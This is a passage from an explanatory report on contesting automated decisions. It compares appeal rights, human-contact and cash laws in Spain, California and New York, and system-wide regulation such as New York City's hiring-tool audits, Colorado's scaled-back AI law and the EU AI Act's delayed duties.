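The usual solution is to leave the message in a folder where the recipient can find it. This gives the recipient a real alternative, because they know where the folder is and can retrieve a message in seconds, but the sender may never learn what happened. If the service blocks everything from a small firm's address, however, it has made one large decision rather than thousands of small ones, and it could realistically give the firm a reason and a review. The same would apply if a feed stopped showing a video maker's posts altogether.

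### Who appeals

Even a good appeals process helps only the people who use it, and Huq thinks they will mostly be the better-off. In 2020, the pandemic forced England to cancel its school-leaving exams, and the exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. Writing in Psyche, Huq assumes for the sake of argument that the model favoured wealthier schools, as its critics alleged. He predicts that if students could appeal individually, wealthier families would be more likely to do so and would get more of the unfairly low grades raised. Wealthier students would also keep any grades that were too high, because nobody appeals against those. The government dropped the model within days and went back to the teachers' grades, so his prediction was not tested in that case.

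In a made-up example, the model gives 20 state school students and ten private school students a grade that is too low. If 20% of the state school students and 60% of the private school students appeal, and every appeal succeeds, 16 wrong grades remain at the state schools and four at the private ones. State school students had twice as many of these errors as private school students before the appeals, and have four times as many afterwards.

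But the total has also fallen from 30 to 20, and four state school students have better grades than they would have had without appeals. The others are worse off only if they are competing with the successful private school students for the same university places. They often are, so Huq's objection is serious for exams. It is much weaker for suspended accounts, because restoring one person's account takes nothing from another honest user.

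England's ordinary exam reviews provide some evidence, although they deal with mistakes by human markers. Schools Week's *Independent schools challenge twice as many exam results than state schools* reported older figures showing that private schools asked for a review of one A-level result in eight, and state schools and colleges one in 13. That supports Huq's claim that the better-off appeal more. He also worries that they will win higher grades they don't deserve. Private schools' requests succeeded about as often as state schools', whereas one would expect a lower success rate if private schools were sending in many hopeless cases. It seems more likely that state schools leave valid complaints unmade.

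Money is one likely reason. FE Week reported that a review could cost up to £50 a paper, refunded if it succeeded. Tes' *Revealed* (2025) describes a survey suggesting that state schools in the most deprived areas are six times as likely as private schools to pay for reviews themselves. A school that pays from its own budget has a reason to pursue only the cases most likely to succeed. Students usually can't request a review themselves, because exam boards accept direct requests only from private candidates, according to *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation*.

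These missed reviews matter because, according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*, reviewers found a marking error in 38.8% of the 513,045 exam components they checked in summer 2025. Schools choose which papers to challenge, so the error rate for all papers is surely lower, and many of the errors won't have changed a grade.

Poorer people may also have more decisions to appeal. In American data, insurers denied 2.11% of preventive care claims from people in households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% from those in households earning $100,000 or more, according to *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*. Other people, though, don't need an appeal procedure. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" to describe the human attention that elites get, for example in content moderation, while everyone else deals with automation.

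Free advice would help people who can't afford an expert or don't write well, but only if they look for it. An organisation can also file a representative complaint for many people at once, as the French group did for 171 Uber drivers. This can help even people who would never have complained themselves. The Uber case took six years to result in a fine, so representative complaints are better for ending a bad practice than for getting someone back to work.

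AI assistants are quick and cheap. Claimable, an American company, writes and files an appeal against an insurer's denial for $50, according to Awesome Capital's *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026). But according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, one early investor said selling to patients alone doesn't work at scale, and Claimable has signed deals with four drugmakers to appeal on patients' behalf. A drugmaker gains a sale when the patient wins. Patients who are refused an expensive branded drug may therefore get free help, while those who are refused physiotherapy have to pay or write their own appeals.

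None of these measures replaces an easy appeal. If a suspension notice gave the reason and included a reply box and a phone number for people who prefer to explain aloud, many people wouldn't need an assistant.

### Laws that promise a person or an offline route

Several governments have recently passed or proposed laws that guarantee people contact with a human or a way to avoid digital services:

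| Law | What people can get | Who must provide it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | A person on the phone, within three minutes in 95% of cases | Essential services and large companies | Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt |
| California, AB 1609 | A human agent within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | January 2027 |
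| New York City, proposed rule | The option of a person instead of a chatbot | Businesses using automated customer service | Proposed October 2026 |
| New York State, cash law | Payment in cash at no extra charge | Shops and food stores | Since 21 March 2026 |
| New York City, Local Law 116 | Applications and progress updates by phone | The Department for the Aging | Enacted in 2026 |

California's law became much weaker before it reached the governor. The version the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced in January required a live representative within five minutes. CalChamber (2026), writing for a business coalition, objected that the bill wasn't limited to paid services. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* added that demand for help fluctuates, so companies would have to hire enough agents for busy periods.

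The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), requires only a "good faith effort" to meet the 15-minute limit, which companies can satisfy by following reasonable commercial standards. It excludes free services, hospitals and credit reference agencies, so it wouldn't help Farah with her free account or Dana with the errors in her credit file. Customers can't sue, and public prosecutors can seek at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

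Fifteen minutes may also be too long. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of those, only 28% would wait more than five minutes. Someone who has lost access to her money would no doubt wait longer than the average customer, but many people with smaller problems will probably give up before the fifteen minutes are over.

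Compliance with Spain's law is easier to check than compliance with California's. Spain requires companies to assess their customer service every year and publish the results with an audit report, according to Garrigues' *The new customer service law reshapes consumer protection*. California doesn't require companies to record how long people wait, so a prosecutor may have trouble proving that they waited too long. Spain also bars companies from using answering machines or similar devices as their only customer service, and requires them to accept complaints at their premises if they have any open to the public, according to Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026). Spain's twelve-month adaptation period hasn't ended, so there is no good evidence yet on whether its stricter approach works.

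New York City's proposal would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with a machine, provide help within a reasonable time and stop sending people back to menus that don't answer their questions. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the city calls it the first rule of its kind in the country, although California's governor had signed AB 1609 three weeks earlier. In the EU, a new right to ask for a human instead of a chatbot covers financial services sold at a distance. *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson) reports that Ireland's Department of Finance was still implementing it in July 2026.

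These customer service laws guarantee a conversation but not a review. AB 1609 doesn't require the agent to have the power to change a decision. If software closes a customer's account, she could reach an employee within 15 minutes who reads the same screen and tells her the decision is final. To get a different result, she would need one of the rights to human review described earlier.

Laws that require shops to accept cash work well at preventing penalties for using an alternative. If a bank's fraud software freezes someone's card, she can still buy food with cash, and shops in New York State may not charge her more for it (ABC7 New York, *New York State law requiring stores to accept cash payments takes effect*, 2026). A shop there can refuse cash if it has a machine that converts it to a prepaid card without a fee (Bond, Schoeneck & King, *Cash is Back*). Illinois will require businesses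 to accept cash for purchases under $500 from 2028 (Nawrocki, *Retailers in Illinois Will Be Required to Accept Cash*, 2026). A right to pay cash is unusually easy to use because the customer needs no form or reviewer and can see at once whether the shop is obeying the law.

Rights to offline public services are less common. In 2023, FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found that only France and Latvia had both general e-government laws and laws on particular services that guaranteed equal access as services went digital. A Brazilian bill introduced in February 2026 would forbid replacing human service entirely with digital channels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2026). In Britain, the charity Age UK wants a legal right to use all public services offline. In its survey of 1,000 people over 60, a third said life was harder than five years earlier because more services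 were online, Morning Star's *Charity calls for older people to have legal right* reports.

New York City's Local Law 116 is more specific than most. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 821* (2026), people must be able to start and complete an application by phone, find out which documents they still need and check the application's progress. That would meet most of Joan's needs, because she could do by phone what other people do online. But the law covers only one department, so an older New Yorker might arrange home-delivered meals by phone and still need the internet for a benefit that another agency runs.

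## Individual rights compared with regulation of whole systems

A phone line, an appeal and an opt-out all depend on the affected person to act. Many critics think lawmakers should rely less on individuals and regulate the software itself, ideally before it makes any decisions. Their main argument is that some serious harms don't show up in any single case.

### Harms that only appear in the aggregate

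Suppose an employer's software passes 500 of 1,000 male applicants but only 400 of 1,000 equally qualified women. If it had passed women at the same rate as men, another 100 would have passed, but none of the 600 rejected women can tell whether she is one of them. If she asks for a review, the reviewer will find that the facts about her are correct and her score is below the threshold. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, makes the same point about online loans. A customer can't see whether the bank turns down a disproportionate share of women, and the bank may not know either.

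People can also lose out without anyone deciding against them. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an experiment with simulated web users, some declared as men and others as women. The simulated men more often saw advertisements from Google for a coaching service that promised large salaries. A woman who never saw the advertisement would have had no decision to appeal.

Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin offender, could draw only on his own case when he challenged his risk score, and he lost in 2016. The same year, ProPublica journalists compared the scores that the program, COMPAS, had given thousands of defendants with what those people later did. They found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk and then not reoffend, a difference no defendant could have found in his own file. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same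 risk for both groups, so people still disagree about whether COMPAS was unfair.

Even when people can see a mistake, most don't complain, and those who win usually change only their own result, as happened with Robodebt.

### What regulators could do instead

One proposal is the impact assessment, in which an organisation writes down what a system is for, what data it uses, whom it could harm and how it will prevent that. This makes the organisation consider these questions while the system is still easy to change. But the organisation is assessing itself, and it can ignore an unwelcome answer. The Robodebt commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging would need a change in the law, but the scheme went ahead without one.

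In an independent audit, an outsider tests the system. The DSA requires audits of the largest platforms, and New York City requires them for some hiring software, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains. Regulators could also license systems as they license medicines, or ban some uses. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so workers covered by the ban don't have to prove that the software misread them.

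Ben Green's review found that human overseers mostly can't do what policies expect of them. He proposes "institutional oversight" of government software. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

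Robodebt would probably have failed such a test. The agency could have taken a few hundred past claimants whose payslips it held, calculated their debts by averaging, and checked the results against the payslips. The errors would have been obvious for people with uneven incomes. But the proposal requires someone outside the agency to read the evidence critically, and it fits private companies less well because legislatures don't approve their systems, such as a marketplace's fraud detector.

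Workers and users could also have rights as a group. The EU's directive on platform work requires platforms to consult workers' representatives about automated systems and to evaluate the systems' effects with them at least every two years. If 300 couriers compare notices and find that 40 lost access after their GPS failed near the same tunnel, they have identified a fault that each courier alone might have mistaken for bad luck. Social media users rarely have such representatives. The DSA lets them ask an organisation to complain for them, but a platform doesn't have to consult users before it changes how it ranks content.

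### What audits have found in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best test of mandatory audits so far. An employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The audit must report an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In the example above, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

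Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these documents because the city kept no public collection. They found 116 audits published by early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons involving race, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

The audits may reveal less than this suggests, because 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 45 of 100 women pass and half of the men do, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women whom the software rejected, the women's true pass rate is 45 out of 150 and the ratio is 0.6. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed the worst case like this for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they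 assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% were below 0.8.

Some audits hardly tested the software. At least one used scores from a random number generator, which would tend to make all groups look equal however biased the real tool was. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

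The required measure can miss bias even when the data are good. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group scoring above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are above the median, but the top 20 scorers are 18 men and two women. The audit ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the top 20, 2% of the women and 18% of the men get interviews, a ratio of about 0.11. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the measure can't reliably detect bias. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, so they were criticising a rule that brought their firm business.

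Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that any fixed cut-off also works badly for groups of very different sizes. Suppose 50% of the most successful group pass. A group of 20 applicants whom the software treats equally well still has about a 13% chance of getting a ratio below 0.8 by bad luck. If 42% of 2,000 women pass, their ratio is 0.84, which looks acceptable, but the shortfall is 160 women and is very unlikely to be due to luck.

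*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, the law applies only if the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, so an employer can avoid it by giving managers that role. Audit requirements, like individual rights, therefore give employers an incentive to add a token reviewer.

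New York City hasn't done much to check compliance with its AI hiring law. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city inspectors reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

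Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools because of the law, even without enforcement. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly those employers choose people by hand. Applicants may request an alternative to the software, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one.

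### What complaints can find

New York's results show that a weak audit law achieves little, not that audits can't work. But even a good audit has blind spots. Suppose a fault affects one decision in 10,000, and an auditor examines 1,000 decisions at random. If the fault affects a share $r$ of decisions and the auditor checks $n$ of them, then

$$\text{chance of seeing the fault at least once} = 1-(1-r)^n$$

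This comes to about 10%. But if the system makes 10 million decisions, the fault harms 1,000 people. Even if only 1% of them complain, the company gets ten complaints. Somebody has to compare those complaints to find the fault, because ten reviewers who each see one may put it down to chance.

Auditors also have to decide in advance what to look for. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that regulation concentrates on specified uses and numerical differences between groups, and that audit research identifies the discovery of new harms as neglected. Local Law 144 covers only race and sex, so an audit under it wouldn't have had to examine age at iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software allegedly rejected older applicants. According to the federal complaint, one woman found out when she reapplied with a later date of birth and the company offered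 her an interview. The federal agency then sued on behalf of the other rejected applicants too. The Uber drivers' complaint about individual suspensions likewise led to a general sanction.

The companies may also influence the auditors, whom they usually choose and pay. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Companies may not publish bad results, so this doesn't prove the auditor was dishonest, but job seekers would be misled either way.

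Finally, even a good system makes mistakes. If a lender's software wrongly refuses 1% of a million creditworthy applicants, it may pass every audit, but 10,000 people still need someone to correct their refusals. Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision would not guarantee them that correction either.

### Why the two approaches need each other

Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar, argues in *Binary Governance* (2019) that lawmakers should combine individual rights with regulation of whole systems. She distinguishes three reasons for regulating automated decisions. One is to correct errors and bias, which she thinks regulating systems usually does better. The others are to respect people's dignity and to make decision-makers justify their power, and for these, individual rights matter in themselves.

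Each approach also makes the other more effective. Kaminski expects much system-wide regulation to be collaborative, with the government setting goals and companies working out how to meet them, because the companies know their systems best. That gives companies plenty of room to act in their own interest. People who can demand explanations and contest decisions provide an outside check. Assessments and audits, in turn, produce the records people need to contest decisions. Dana, whose credit file contained a stranger's missed payments, could get them removed much faster if the lender already had to record where each fact came from.

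Her argument is convincing for laws that do both jobs properly, but weaker for a law that does both badly, such as New York's, where applicants often don't know that software screened them and can't learn from the audits whether it treated them fairly. For the combination to work, companies must use what they learn from complaints. The law could, for example, require a company to record why it reversed each decision and search for the same fault in decisions that nobody contested.

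### What Colorado dropped and kept

Colorado tried to combine the two approaches in 2024, then largely abandoned system-wide duties. The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) with its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from January 2027.

| Duty or right | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the system | Yes | Dropped |
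| Run a risk management programme | Yes | Dropped |
| Assess the system's impact every year | Yes | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of finding it | Dropped |
| Tell people that software will be involved | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, and the software's part | Description of the decision and the software's part |
| Let people correct their data | Yes | Yes |
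| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Developers must still tell the businesses that buy their systems about intended uses and known limitations, and both must keep records for three years. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, but the 2026 law no longer requires anyone to look for it. The employer whose software passed too few women would have had to check for this problem every year under the 2024 law, unless it was a small firm exempt from that duty. Now each of the 600 rejected women can ask for a review, but quite possibly none of the reviews will reveal the problem.

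The new law also changes individual rights. It defines human review better by requiring the reviewer to have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output. But it no longer expressly requires an explanation of the main reasons for a decision. It also excludes content moderation and fraud prevention, and covers work only where there is or may be an employer and an employee. It therefore would not help Farah, whose shop was suspended, and probably would not help a self-employed courier.

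Under both laws, only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so the people affected can't sue to enforce them. Legislators gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the new law in its first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time. Until 2030, the department must also usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before suing under the new law.

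Business pressure was a major reason for the change. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* says that companies had criticised the impact assessments and risk duties in particular. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that worries about overregulation and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws led to a bipartisan committee, whose recommendations became the new law. The old law, due to take effect on 30 June, also faced a lawsuit, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the new law too.

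Small and medium-sized businesses reasonably objected to yearly paperwork, especially if nobody was going to read it. But Colorado repealed the old law's system-wide duties before they took effect, so it never found out what they would have cost or achieved. Crenshaw complains that the state hasn't estimated the cost of even the lighter rules. DLA Piper (2026) sees the repeal as part of a national trend towards narrower laws.

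### The delay in Europe

The EU has kept its system-wide duties but postponed them. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and design for human oversight. Until 2 December 2027, people harmed by such systems must rely mostly on older law, especially their rights under the GDPR.

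Some general duties already apply. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before a company bases significant decisions on extensive automated evaluation of people, though the company doesn't normally have to publish it. The DSA's audits cover the largest platforms, and the AI Act's bans are in force. But none requires a supplier to put hiring software through the AI Act's full set of checks before selling it.

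The delay therefore leaves individuals with more responsibility for challenging decisions and fewer means of doing so. Without it, a rejected applicant could have supported her case with the records that the AI Act requires. She probably can't rely on the Act's right to an explanation before December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR might help Anna, whom software rejected without human involvement, but perhaps not Ben, because an employee clicked to approve his rejection.

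### Which harms each approach can reach

| Harm | Individual rights | Regulation of systems |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's debt in one credit file | Yes, if she can see the file | Seldom |
| A rare fault in a large system | Yes, if somebody compares complaints | Often missed |
| A faulty formula used on everyone | Slowly | Yes, if the tester is independent |
| Software that passes fewer women | Seldom | Yes, if the audit measures it properly |
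| A job advertisement that women don't see | Hardly ever | Yes, if someone tests for it |
| The same person refused by every lender | Seldom | Only if the regulator compares lenders |
| A harsh rule applied correctly | No | No |

Individual rights and regulation of whole systems both have difficulty when several employers or lenders use the same model, because each firm's refusals look normal by themselves. A regulator could match records across firms to find people whom several had refused, but New York's audits examine each tool separately, and the assessments Colorado abandoned would have examined each business's own systems.

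Neither approach can do much about a harsh rule that the software applies correctly, such as the all-or-nothing rule in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. An auditor could have confirmed that the sums were right, and a reviewer would have reached the same result. The parents needed the courts to read the law differently or parliament to change it.
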